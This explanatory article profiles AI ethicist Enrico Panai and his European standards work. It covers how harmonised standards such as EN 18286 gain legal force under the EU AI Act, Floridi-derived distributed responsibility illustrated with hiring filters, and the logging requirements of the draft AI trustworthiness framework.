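# Enrico Panai on AI ethics and harmonised standards for the EU AI Act

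## Panai's work and how a European AI standard gains legal force

Enrico Panai is an Italian philosopher of information who works in France as a consultant, teacher and writer on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). He also chairs, as convenor, a European working group that drafts technical standards on the foundational and societal aspects of AI. Several of those standards support the AI Act, the regulation that the European Union adopted in 2024 to govern AI systems according to their risk.

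The Act's most detailed requirements concern high-risk AI systems, which legislators thought could seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which places a system on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer, which uses the system professionally, also has duties. A provider must manage risks, govern its data and make human oversight possible, but the Act gives little technical detail on how to do so or how an inspector could check the result.

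Harmonised standards are meant to supply that detail. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, to support an EU law. The Commission then cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A product that follows the cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

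### Career

Panai studied philosophy at the University of Sassari in Sardinia, where he also earned his doctorate. *Enrico Panai*, a speaker profile from the Italian energy company Enel, gives his doctoral subject as AI ethics and cybergeography, the study of digital networks as a kind of space. His thesis was titled "Latent Cyber Battlefields in Tourism", according to Shiv Nadar University's *Seminar on Why Ethics is relevant for AI algorithm compliance*. He taught digital humanities at Sassari for six or seven years (his biographies differ) and has worked in France since 2007, mostly as a consultant to large companies. In 2017 he studied cybersecurity awareness at a state security institute in Paris.

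His consultancy, BeEthical.be, advises companies on AI and data ethics. AIhub's *The Machine Ethics Podcast* (2025) also lists teaching posts in responsible AI at EMlyon Business School, ISEP in Paris and the Catholic University in Milan. According to a 2024 biography from ACM, the computing society, he has been president of the Association of AI Ethicists since 2022 and sits on the board of ForHumanity, a non-profit that develops independent audits for AI.

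Panai translated Luciano Floridi's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* into French. Floridi is the philosopher behind information ethics, which judges actions by their effect on the whole environment of informational entities. StandICT.eu's *Enrico Panai* describes projects that Panai carried out with support from StandICT.eu, an EU programme that funds European experts to take part in standards committees. The funded topics include AI-enhanced nudging (the use of AI to steer people's choices) and the competences of AI ethicists. Floridi's influence extends to this standards work, as one proposal on the site would use "distributed morality mechanisms", a phrase Floridi uses, to reduce the risks of systems with many agents.

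### His three standards roles

Panai holds posts at the national, international and European levels, and the committees concerned have quite different powers.

Panai's national post is at AFNOR, the French standards body. ACM's 2024 biography lists him as a member of the French national committee on AI; by February 2025, when AIhub published its profile, his main role was as an officer of that committee. AFNOR decides which comments France sends on a draft and how it votes. Every national body in the European system does the same through a group called a mirror committee. *CEN/CLC/JTC 21/WG 4*, a page from the German standards body DIN, names the German committee that mirrors the group Panai chairs.

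Internationally, he takes part in the trustworthiness group of SC 42, the AI committee run jointly by the world standards organisations ISO and IEC. The undated Enel profile mentions his ISO/IEC work but not when it began. A sheet by Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists trustworthiness as the third of SC 42's working groups, alongside groups on foundational standards, data, use cases and computational approaches. SC 42's standards are meant for use worldwide, and publication by ISO and IEC does not by itself give them legal effect under the AI Act.

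Panai's most relevant post here is European. He convenes working group 4 (WG 4) of JTC 21, a joint committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. CEN and CENELEC are two of the three standards organisations that the EU recognises. Danish Standards runs the committee's secretariat, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022). A later sheet by Portail Qualité says the committee's task is to write AI standards that meet the needs of Europe's market and society, and above all to support EU law and policy. StandICT.eu lists Panai as convenor of WG 4, but ACM's 2024 biography mentions only two project posts in JTC 21, as chair of the work on nudging and co-chair of the work on ethicists' competences. He may well have become convenor after that biography appeared, though it may also have left the post out for brevity.

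WG 4 concentrates on AI trustworthiness. *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), also lists fundamental rights, competence requirements for ethicists, tools for handling ethical issues and, as a new field, the environmental impact of AI. The group can agree on a text and send it onward, but it cannot adopt a standard. Its convenor, who runs the meetings and steers the experts to consensus, has even less power. WG 4 drafts are therefore weak evidence of what Panai believes, and his own essays don't show what the committee has agreed.

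French views can influence a European standard at two stages. Experts apply to join JTC 21 through their national standards body, so those who join through AFNOR can propose wording while a group is still drafting. AFNOR later comments and votes on the finished draft for France. Outsiders can try to influence national votes. When JTC 21 was considering whether to start work on its trustworthiness framework, an early issue of the ETUC newsletter urged civil society organisations to contact their national bodies and argue for approval, rejection or abstention.

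The international route is longer. AFNOR can argue for its position in SC 42, and JTC 21 can then refer to the resulting international standard or adopt it in full, under agreements such as the Vienna agreement between CEN and ISO. In its published answers on AI standards, the European Commission says it prefers international standards where they fit the Act. However, it found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for setting up an AI management system within an organisation, did not match the quality management system the Act requires, and it asked for a new European standard.

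### One requirement, from the Act to the Official Journal

That new standard is the best example of the process because it is the first to have completed it. ETUC does not list it among WG 4's subjects, but the drafts of Panai's group would have to pass the same stages to gain the same legal force.

The starting point is Article 17 of the AI Act, under which the provider of a high-risk system must run a quality management system: documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring what it sells. Article 40 obliges the Commission to ask the standards bodies for standards, and the Commission did so in May 2023, before the Act was final. Its standardisation request covers ten subjects:

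- risk management
- governance and quality of datasets
- record keeping through logs
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management, including monitoring after a system is on the market
- conformity assessment, the procedure for checking a system against the requirements

The request specifies which legal requirements each standard should aim to cover. It also set a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. The Commission updated the request in June 2025 and moved the deadline to August, which they also missed, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026.

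JTC 21's experts then wrote the draft, prEN 18286 ("prEN" marks a European standard that is not yet adopted). Commission officials take no part in drafting such standards, but they attend plenary and working group meetings as observers and counsellors and can point out early where a text departs from the Act.

On 30 October 2025, the draft entered the enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote. It was the first AI Act standard to reach this stage, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of a Commission page. The consultation closed on 29 December, according to *AI standards crucial for AI Act compliance*, by the Dutch law firm ICTRecht. A European standard normally faces a second, formal vote after the enquiry. But in October 2025, after the deadlines had passed, CEN and CENELEC decided that AI Act drafts could go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote,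 according to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*. This saves time, but national bodies lose a last chance to reject a text that has changed since they voted on it.

CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Its name lost the prefix and became EN 18286:2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as providing requirements and guidance for defining, implementing and maintaining a quality management system in any sector.

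At that point the standard still had no special legal status. Smith writes in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that before citation, a standard is "merely a European standard", however technically sound. The Commission must first assess whether the standard accurately reflects the Act. If it does, the Commission adopts a decision to publish the reference, as it explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. For EN 18286 this took three months. The Commission's Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, almost three and a half years after the first request.

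EN 18286 was then the only cited AI Act standard. The European Parliament's briefing of 21 October 2026 lists the rest, including the trustworthiness drafts from WG 4, as still in development.

In November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the drafting of EU standards for AI more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission has also proposed a new law on European standardisation to replace Regulation 1025/2012, the legal basis for the whole procedure. Adach (2026) discusses this proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*.

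### What the presumption gives a provider

The main benefit of following a cited standard is that the burden of proof shifts to the authority, which has to show that a provider's system does not meet the requirement. The provider does not have to make the case for compliance from scratch. An annex to each cited standard maps the Act's requirements to the standard's clauses, so both sides can see what the presumption covers.

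Under Article 40, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, the presumption of conformity holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". Even a flawless quality management system therefore gives a provider no presumption about its data or its accuracy. Authorities can also rebut the presumption with evidence that a particular system falls short. The presumption has no bearing on whether the system is a good idea.

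The European Commission evidently regards EN 18286 as a proper harmonised standard for Article 17, but a lawyer could argue from the wording of Article 40(1) alone that the presumption of conformity has a weaker legal basis there than it does for requirements such as human oversight. For high-risk systems, Article 40(1) attaches the presumption to Section 2 of the Act's chapter on them, and the Commission's revised standardisation request identifies the relevant requirements as Articles 9 to 15. Article 17 is in Section 3. Parliament and Council did not change Article 40(1) when they amended the Act in 2026, although they added a passage to Article 40(2) that refers to a presumption for Sections 2 and 3 together.

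Following a harmonised standard is formally voluntary. A provider may comply with the Act by other means and document how, but it then bears the burden of proof. Certain EU product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. Where the product contains a high-risk AI system, Article 43(3) now allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications (technical rules that the Commission adopts), covering every requirement in Section 2. A quality management standard alone does not meet that condition.

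### When the high-risk rules apply

Delays to the standards have already contributed to a change in the law. Under the original Act, most high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August 2026 and the rest a year later. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, days before the old deadline. In its recitals, the legislators cite the delayed standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons.

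| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Parliament and Council have moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those cited under the AI Act.

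A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date may keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company with a nearly finished product therefore has some reason to launch before December 2027, and the later the remaining standards arrive, the more systems will have been designed without them.

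## Information ethics and responsibility shared among many agents

Panai sets out the theory behind his work in *Code of Data Ethics* (2023), a template that ForHumanity published for organisations to adopt. He opens by saying that its philosophy, tools and methods are "often a practical elaboration" of Floridi's published work, and that any misreading is his own. An organisation that adopts the Code should already have a general code of ethics that states its values. The Code adds concepts and procedures for applying those values to data, algorithms and AI. Version 1.0 contains the public part, on principles and method, but only a table of contents for the private part, on what to do at each stage of data processing.

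### The infosphere and levels of abstraction

In information ethics, Floridi describes people, animals, plants and artefacts alike as informational entities, meaning bundles of properties that interact with one another. The infosphere is the whole environment made up of these entities, their processes and their relations. It is much wider than the internet and includes rivers and job applicants, for example. Every entity in it has some minimal moral worth, according to Floridi, and a digital ethicist's main concern should be the well-being of the infosphere as a whole.

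This description uses one level of abstraction among many. A level of abstraction is the set of features someone chooses to observe and analyse in a thing. In Panai's example, a sailor needs nautical charts and a motorcyclist needs road maps, so the choice of transport fixes the level of abstraction. The sailor must also choose the right scale, because a chart of the whole Atlantic won't show the rocks near a port in Brittany. Panai calls this second choice the level of granularity. He cites Floridi at length on abstraction but nobody on granularity, which seems to be his own small addition. It is useful in practice because a company can examine hiring software one score at a time, one tool at a time or as a whole process, and may see a problem at one scale that it would miss at another.

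Floridi (2008), in *Information Ethics*, argued that a level of abstraction always serves a purpose, and that the purpose makes some levels better than others. A child can play with his father's shoes as ships, but nobody can reach America in them. Floridi was replying to Bernd Carsten Stahl, who had called his claims to universality unclear and possibly contradictory. The argument also answers a related objection, that people who may choose any level of abstraction can reach any moral conclusion they like. But people can still disagree about the purpose. A company that studies its hiring software to cut costs will look at different features from one that is searching for unfair treatment, and the method gives the first company no reason to prefer the second purpose.

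### The moral situation

Panai calls the moral situation, meaning any action by an agent that affects a recipient, "the fundamental object of ethics". True dilemmas are a rare kind of moral situation. Following Floridi, he models the moral situation on object-oriented programming, in which software objects with their own properties exchange messages. The illustration in the right-hand column below does not come from the Code.

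| Element | Meaning | Software ranks a job applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The person, program or mixed group that acts | The software and the recruiter using it |
| Patient | Whoever or whatever the action affects | The applicant |
| Information process | The action itself | The ranking |
| Shell | Each party's own store of information, a partial picture of the world | For the software, data on past hires |
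| Factual information | Facts about this particular situation | The applicant's qualifications |
| Envelope | The space within which the agent's action takes effect | The vacancy and everyone competing for it |

The infosphere surrounds all of this. Panai compares the envelope to the range of motion of a robot's arm, and he uses the shell to explain biased data. He argues that if a group of men assembles a dataset, their view of the world may become part of the shell on which a person or an AI system later acts. He therefore recommends diverse teams to reduce risk, whatever their political appeal. The argument is plausible but incomplete. Records of past discrimination will be skewed no matter who compiles them, so a diverse team helps only if it also compares the data with the facts.

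Information ethics judges an action by whether it leaves the patient, meaning the party it affects, better or worse off. Virtue ethics focuses instead on the agent's character, and duty-based ethics on the action itself. Floridi compares agent, action and patient to the cook, the cooking and the cooked. Focusing on the patient suits software, which may have no character or intentions to judge. This approach sounds like consequentialism, the view that results determine whether an action is right. One difference is that most consequentialists count only beings whose lives can go well or badly for them, whereas Floridi counts everything that exists.

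Some effects are too small to need an ethicist's attention. In Panai's example, printing one employee's document is morally negligible, but a whole company's printing may harm the environment. Someone therefore has to decide where the threshold of moral significance lies and look for small actions that together cross it.

### Distributed morality, step by step

Floridi's *Distributed Morality in an Information Society* (2012) gave mostly benign examples of small actions adding up. One was credit cards from the Co-operative Bank in Britain that paid charities small sums, such as 25p for every £100 spent. The Oxfam cards contributed £3 million between 1994 and 2007.

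Harm can accumulate in the same way, and it is then hard to hold anyone responsible under an ethics based on intention. In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) gives an example in which Alice means to do *a*, Bob means to do *b*, and *a* and *b* together cause *C*. It does not follow that they meant to cause *C*. If neither did, and responsibility requires intention, nobody is responsible for *C*.

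Floridi's solution treats the group as a neural network whose nodes are the agents. Actions pass forward through the network to produce an outcome, and responsibility then passes back from the outcome to every agent. He takes the second step from backpropagation, in which engineers train a neural network by sending its error backwards through the layers.

Panai adapts the procedure for organisations. Suppose a company uses three automated filters in a row: a CV screen, an online test and a scored video interview. Each filter passes 50% of the group A candidates who reach it and 45% of those from group B, so B's pass rate is 90% of A's. Out of 1,000 applicants from each group, 125 from A and about 91 from B pass all three. Group B's overall pass rate is therefore about 73% of A's (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the company investigates only individual filters with a ratio below 80%, it will investigate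 none of them.

The procedure would then run as follows:

1. **Identify the harmful outcome.** The company measures the whole process and finds the 73%.
2. **Trace how the actions propagated.** The network includes the filters, their vendors, the team that chose the training data and the recruiters who set the pass marks.
3. **Assign responsibility to every node.** Each is fully responsible by default, whatever it intended.
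4. **Release nodes that show they were not involved.** The supplier of the calendar software proves that its product only booked interviews.
5. **Correct the process.** Engineers adjust the CV screen until both groups pass at the same rate.
6. **Repeat.** The two remaining filters still leave group B at 81%. If the company's target is 90%, it has to go round again.

To reach 90% overall by improving all three filters equally, the company would need a ratio of about 96.5% at each one, so a tolerance that seems strict for a single tool can be far too loose for a chain of them.

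Most of this procedure comes from Floridi. He speaks of correcting the outcome, while Panai speaks of correcting the nodes, which gives a manager a more definite task. The comparison with neural networks explains why responsibility should be passed backwards, but not why every agent should be equally responsible. Training corrects each connection according to its own contribution to the error, whereas Floridi initially makes every agent equally and maximally responsible.

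The target also has to come from elsewhere. Floridi says the cycle ends when the outcome is satisfactory according to a chosen theory of value, and he accepts that the same mechanism could turn a good outcome into a bad one. Panai takes the target from the organisation's own values. For organisations without clear values, he suggests five principles from Floridi and colleagues: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability (understanding a system and knowing who answers for it). Obeying the law is a precondition. This is workable, but it fits poorly with an ethics centred on the patient, because the company decides when it has treated the rejected candidates well enough.

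### Whether everything has moral value

Floridi's most disputed premise is that informational entities have some moral value in themselves. Brey (2008), in *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?*, reconstructs his argument for it. People regard humans as valuable even when they have lost their reason through illness or injury, so reason cannot be the only source of value. Some people also respect large rocks and works of art. The minimum these things all have in common is that they are information objects, so every information object must have at least a little intrinsic value.

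Brey accepts the argument that value extends beyond humans but rejects its last step, which extends intrinsic value to everything. We can respect a thing without thinking it has intrinsic value, as when we respect a flag for what it symbolises or a stranger's property for the stranger's sake. Even if rocks and paintings do have intrinsic value, they might have it for different reasons, which would not apply to everything else.

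Floridi replied that Brey had reversed his argument, which is that things deserve respect because they have value. He then shifted the burden of proof, saying that we should treat something as valuable unless there is an argument that it is intrinsically worthless. Brey had objected that people do not normally value information objects in this way. Floridi answered that people have also failed to value slaves, women and Jews, so common opinion proves little.

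That fairly answers an appeal to common opinion, but it does little to establish the premise. Opponents of slavery could point to people whose lives were going badly for them, but a spreadsheet has no life that could go badly for it. Doyle (2010) likewise argues that Floridi gives no adequate reason to extend the moral community beyond beings that can suffer or have preferences. Capurro, in *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology*, calls the infosphere "nothing but a Platonic phantasy".

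Brey also complains that the theory gives a human being and a vat of toxic waste the same value, since both are information objects. Floridi describes this value as minimal and easy to override, so he need not protect the waste when doing so would harm a person. But Brey expects some things to have extra worth, and points out that it must come from outside information ethics. He seems right, since the value that all entities share will not settle hard cases.

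Doyle finds the practical implications of information ethics mostly unclear. The Code goes some way towards supplying them, but its procedures hardly depend on the disputed premise, so they could stand even if Panai lost the argument. In the hiring example, the moral patients are people. Brey proposes that many objects deserve respect because of their actual or potential value to persons, and on that basis a company would still have to handle a personnel file with care. Panai quotes Floridi as saying that those who deal with personal information "are dealing with human beings themselves".

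The Code's principle of "semantic continuity", a duty to slow the loss of meaning in data, comes closer to needing the wider premise. But Panai illustrates it with a person who holds the keys to every door in a city without knowing which key fits which door, so the harm is still to someone who needs to get in.

### Whether responsibility without fault is fair

The premise that people can be responsible without fault matters far more to Panai's procedure. Floridi was inspired by strict liability, the legal rule under which a dog's owner pays for a bite even if nobody can prove carelessness. He raises the objection that this is unfair and calls it reasonable. He replies partly that some cases are tragic, because people are sometimes responsible for what they could not have prevented. In other cases, he says, common knowledge partly makes up for the missing intention. All the agents know the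 rule, know that the others know it, and so on, which gives them a reason to restrain themselves and each other. Panai therefore advises training staff and announcing the rule publicly.

Even when a rule is common knowledge, though, people may not know about the harm. A recruiter may know that everyone answers for the result and not know that group B's relative pass rate is 73%. Porter (2021) notes that unforeseen harms from autonomous systems support the argument that humans have too little control and knowledge to be morally responsible for them. Some people also have less control than others. Floridi concedes in a footnote that a successful executive is in a position to challenge an immoral policy or resign, while a young employee often is not.

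Two Dutch court cases that Floridi discusses suggest a fairer rule. Dutch law allowed two cyclists to ride side by side. When a third joined them, the Supreme Court ruled in 1948 that all three were fully responsible, since any of them could easily have put things right. In 1931 it had ruled on a fourth boat that moored beside three others on a river where the limit was three. It held only the fourth responsible, because moving the others would have been much harder.

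The three boats were part of the problem, because without them there would have been no row of four. The court released them because they could not easily fix it. The override clause, which Floridi states and Panai repeats, mentions only agents who show that they were not involved. Floridi also suggests dividing responsibility according to each agent's ability to avoid the harm. Panai leaves out both the court cases and this refinement, so his version is harsher than Floridi's. An organisation using the Code would benefit from restoring both.

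It could also separate the different meanings of "responsible". *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022) proposes distributing civil liability, criminal liability, career consequences and public disapproval separately, so that a weapon's designer might compensate victims while a commander loses a promotion. In the hiring case, the vendor might pay for new tests and the head of recruitment might answer to the board, while a junior recruiter would only have to report pass rates. Faultless responsibility is easy to defend as a duty to help with repairs but much harder to defend as a ground for blame. Yet Floridi calls the agents blameable, and Panai writes of distributing punishments as well as rewards.

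Some of the nodes in the network are machines. Panai follows Floridi and Jeff Sanders in calling AI systems accountable sources of moral action, though not fully responsible ones. *Moral zombies*, an article on why algorithms are not moral agents, ties moral responsibility to self-governance and the ability to respond to reasons. A CV filter would fail that test, and blaming it would achieve nothing, but the procedure requires only that engineers can correct it. Including the filter does not reduce people's responsibility, because every node starts with full responsibility, however large the network is.

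Floridi also warns that his mechanism could make people too cautious and stifle innovation, because nobody would use a shared resource if a single use made them fully responsible for its depletion. He suggests incentives for reasonable risks, comparable to liability insurance. Panai expects almost the opposite. He presents the redistribution of responsibility as a way to avoid missed opportunities when organisations are nervous about using AI. Both effects are possible, and which is stronger probably depends on how severe the penalties are.

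### Ethical choices without an ethical process

An organisation cannot trace responsibility for an ethical choice until it notices that it has made one. Panai's *The latent space of data ethics* (2023) concerns organisations that have not noticed their ethical choices. He argues that in societies that depend heavily on information, almost every organisation collects, uses and shares data, so the space for data ethics already exists within it. This space is latent because nobody has defined it. Responsibilities overlap, some decisions have no clear owner, and staff treat ethical questions as purely legal or technical ones.

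In the hiring example, an engineer may choose the pass mark to keep the number of interviews manageable. That choice also determines how many members of each group get a chance at the job, but nobody discusses it in those terms. Panai thinks companies make this worse when they train only their developers in ethics and leave the decisions to them, a practice he calls "inherently unethical". He says developers should learn when to pass a choice on to someone else.

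Panai proposes that organisations appoint a chief data ethics officer, support that person with a committee and write a code of data ethics. This is his main addition to Floridi, who explains how responsibility could move through a network but does not design the offices that would manage it. Panai's account of how decisions get lost between departments is convincing, but he supports his remedy only by argument, and the Code does not compare organisations that have such an officer with those that do not. A new officer could also become another person to whom everyone else passes the problem, unless the organisation keeps the rule that all nodes remain responsible.

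### Convergence and risk assessment

In 2022 Panai and Rohan Light, a fellow member of ForHumanity, argued that ethical principles for AI and approaches to reducing its risks were growing more alike across the world. They compared this to synchronisation, in which connected pendulums, for example, can fall into step without anything directing them. They considered complete alignment impossible, because ethical reasoning tends to remain incomplete, and undesirable, because universal systems tend to flatten voices from the periphery. They proposed ethics-based audits as a practical tool and illustrated them with a case study.

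There is some evidence that sets of AI principles overlap. *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* (2025) summarises a survey by Jobin and colleagues of 84 such sets, in which transparency appeared in 73 but no principle appeared in all of them. Agreeing on a list of principles also does not settle which matter most. Lee (2026), in *Supplementing Korean artificial intelligence ethical principles*, drew 17 principles from 37 earlier studies and found no consensus in previous research on which should take priority.

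Overlap is weaker evidence for *self*-synchronisation, because documents can resemble each other by drawing on the same source. Panai writes in his Code that the five principles from Floridi and colleagues played a valuable role in the European expert group's guidelines, the OECD's recommendation, the Beijing AI Principles and the Rome Call for AI Ethics. If so, part of the convergence is the spread of one framework, which makes the worry about peripheral voices more pressing.

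With Alessio Tartaro and Zoe Mariangela Cocchiaro, Panai has since designed a tool for assessing the risks of a particular AI application in the setting where it is used (2024). Users identify the risks, analyse them along several ethical dimensions and evaluate them. The tool then shows the results visually and as numbers. Organisations may have a general risk management process but no effective way to apply it to AI, and the tool is meant to address that gap.

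Numbers make risks easier to compare, but they can also look more exact than the judgements behind them. *ff4ERA* (2025), a later framework that gives each type of ethical risk its own score, lists uncertainty, vagueness and incomplete information among the obstacles to such assessments. It handles vague judgements with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. But better calculation doesn't help if a team assesses the wrong thing. A team that scored each of the three hiring filters separately could rate them all as low risk and miss the 73%.

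## The European AI trustworthiness framework

The AI Act needs standards that an outside inspector can check against, so the working group Panai convenes is drafting a series called the AI trustworthiness framework, numbered prEN 18229. Organisations that adopt Panai's Code, by contrast, choose their own values and judge for themselves whether they have lived up to them.

Trustworthiness is a judgement about whether something deserves trust, so nobody can inspect it directly. The framework breaks it down into narrower properties that an inspector can check using evidence, such as whether a system recorded what it did, whether its provider explained its limits, whether a person could have stopped it, and whether its error rate matched the declared rate. Piercosma Bisconti Lucidi, an Italian AI ethics researcher who works on the framework, describes the task in StandICT.eu's *Piercosma Bisconti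 Lucidi* as turning legal obligations into "concrete, auditable technical requirements".

### From one document to five

JTC 21 started with a single broad document. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives the project's start date as 20 March 2024. The document was to contain terminology, "high-level horizontal requirements" (general requirements for every sector) and a method for adapting them to particular stakeholders, fields or applications. StandICT.eu's *Improving the trustworthiness of AI systems with a harmonized standard* describes it as an entry point to more detailed standards on topics such as robustness, accuracy and data quality.

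By late 2025 the framework consisted of two documents, Part 1 on logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 on accuracy and robustness. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a page from the Serbian standards institute, still gives Part 1 the old scope, including the high-level requirements and the method for adapting them. The descriptions in ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) omit both the high-level requirements and the method, and mention only terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on the named subjects. The change was probably necessary, because two inspectors who have only a high-level requirement may disagree about what would satisfy it.

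In February 2026, ETUC reported that WG 4 had sent Part 1 to the Commission for review and was about to send Part 2. Neither went to the enquiry in that form. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that the Serbian institute registered a new Part 3, combining transparency with human oversight, on 11 March. By July those two subjects were also in separate parts, and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) lists transparency as Part 2 and human oversight as Part 3. In August DIN opened separate projects for accuracy and robustness. The committee's reasons for the split are unclear, but the split allowed the logging text to go to a vote before the others.

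| Part | Subject | AI Act | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Article 12 | Enquiry began 28 May 2026 |
| 2 | Transparency | Article 13 | German draft edition dated January 2027 |
| 3 | Human oversight | Article 14 | German comment period closed 7 October 2026 |
| 4 | Accuracy | Article 15 | German project opened 4 August 2026, no draft listed |
| 5 | Robustness | Article 15 | German project opened 4 August 2026, no draft listed |

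Article 15 also covers cybersecurity, which JTC 21 is handling in a separate draft, prEN 18282. DIN's practice of publishing drafts before their edition month helps explain the date for Part 2. It published the September edition of the Part 3 draft on 7 August, so a January edition would normally appear in early December. DIN still lists Part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", with an abstract about transparency.

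The first high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027. EN 18286, the quality management standard, took eleven and a half months from the start of its enquiry to its citation in the Official Journal. At that pace, a part would have to enter the enquiry by mid-December 2026 to be cited in time. Part 2 may just meet that date, but accuracy and robustness probably won't. Even Part 1 will leave providers little time, because the catalogue entry for the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), gives a publication date of 30 May 2027. If the Commission again takes three months to cite the standard, providers will have about three months to apply it before the rules begin.

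The fast track that skips the formal vote could save some time, but the committee would address comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Providers might then have to follow a first edition with faults that reviewers had already pointed out. The fast track also requires a positive vote, which EN 18286 did not get at its enquiry. According to ETUC, it fell short on both the number of countries in favour and the population-weighted count, and drew 1,288 comments.

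### What the logging draft asks for

Part 1 shows most clearly how the framework turns a legal duty into something a company can build. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German electrical engineering association, these records should reveal emerging risks and significant changes to the system, and help the provider monitor it after sale and deployers monitor it in use.

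In the draft, an event is any change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that doesn't happen. If an employer's CV-screening software is supposed to run a bias check every Monday and misses one, that is an event. Other examples in the draft include changes in sensor readings, prediction accuracy, security status and data quality. A provider can't sensibly record every change, so it has to select events according to the purposes in Article 12. The draft has at least one class of events for each purpose. The illustrations in the right-hand column are not from the draft.

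| Legal purpose | Class of events in the draft | Possible entry for CV-screening software |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting risk | Events that help analyse hazardous situations (5.5.2 and 5.5.3) | One group's pass rate falls sharply |
| Spotting substantial modification | Events indicating potential substantial modifications (5.5.4) | An engineer installs a model trained on different data |
| Post-market monitoring | Events for post-market monitoring (5.5.5) | The software fails to read more CVs than usual |
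| Helping deployers monitor | Events for supporting the deployer (5.5.6) | A recruiter overrules a rejection |

The draft's definition of harm, which affects the first row, includes interference with fundamental rights even if the person affected is unaware of it. Rejected applicants rarely know how software ranked them, so a provider that waited for complaints would miss much of the harm. The drafters also note that a provider may not have identified every risk before selling the system, which helps explain why they include a clause on continually reassessing which events to log.

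A substantial modification is a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A planned monthly update that the provider had already assessed would not count. A log entry can therefore only indicate a *potential* substantial modification, and someone has to compare the change with the assessment.

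The logs must be detailed enough for traceability, which the draft defines for Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This test is practical, but it applies to one system at a time. In the earlier hiring example, the three filters might come from three suppliers, each with complete logs. Nobody would discover that group B's pass rate was 73% of group A's unless the employer combined the logs and knew which group each applicant belonged to.

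Providers must also choose a level of traceability by answering questions about each hazardous situation. The first question is whether the harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must keep the logs until someone could identify the harm and attribute it to its source. That could take far longer than the Act's general minimum of six months, since a job applicant, for example, may only learn years later why another person got the job.

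The free sample ends partway through this table of questions. Only the headings are free to read for the later clauses, which cover selecting events (5.3), storing and protecting logs (5.4), defining the event classes in detail (5.5), handling biometric systems (5.6) and documenting the result (6). The same is true of the annex that maps the draft to the Act. Anyone can buy the full text.

### Remote biometric identification

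Article 12 is most specific about remote biometric identification systems. These systems identify people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. VDE lists four things the logs must record at a minimum, and the draft has a clause for each.

Suppose police investigating a robbery compare faces in footage from a railway station with a watchlist of wanted people. The log must first record the **period of use**, meaning when the search started and ended. The draft defines operational use as a continuous period in which the system is active and identifying people. That works well for a 45-minute search, but a system that ran for three months without a break would have only one start and one end, unless the unpublished clause divides the period further.

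The log must also identify the **reference database**. Watchlists change, so the name alone would be of little use to an investigator who needs to know whose faces were on the list that day. The Act also requires a record of the **input data** that led to a match, which here means the image of the passer-by whom the system flagged. The log must also identify the **people who reviewed the match**. Article 14(5) generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it.

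If police then stop the wrong man, these four records let an investigator find out whether the cause was a blurred image, an outdated watchlist or careless review. They are much less useful for finding missed matches. If a wanted woman walks through the station and the system fails to recognise her, the minimum log contains nothing about her. To find such misses, police would have to keep images of everyone who passed, so there is a good privacy argument for not recording them.

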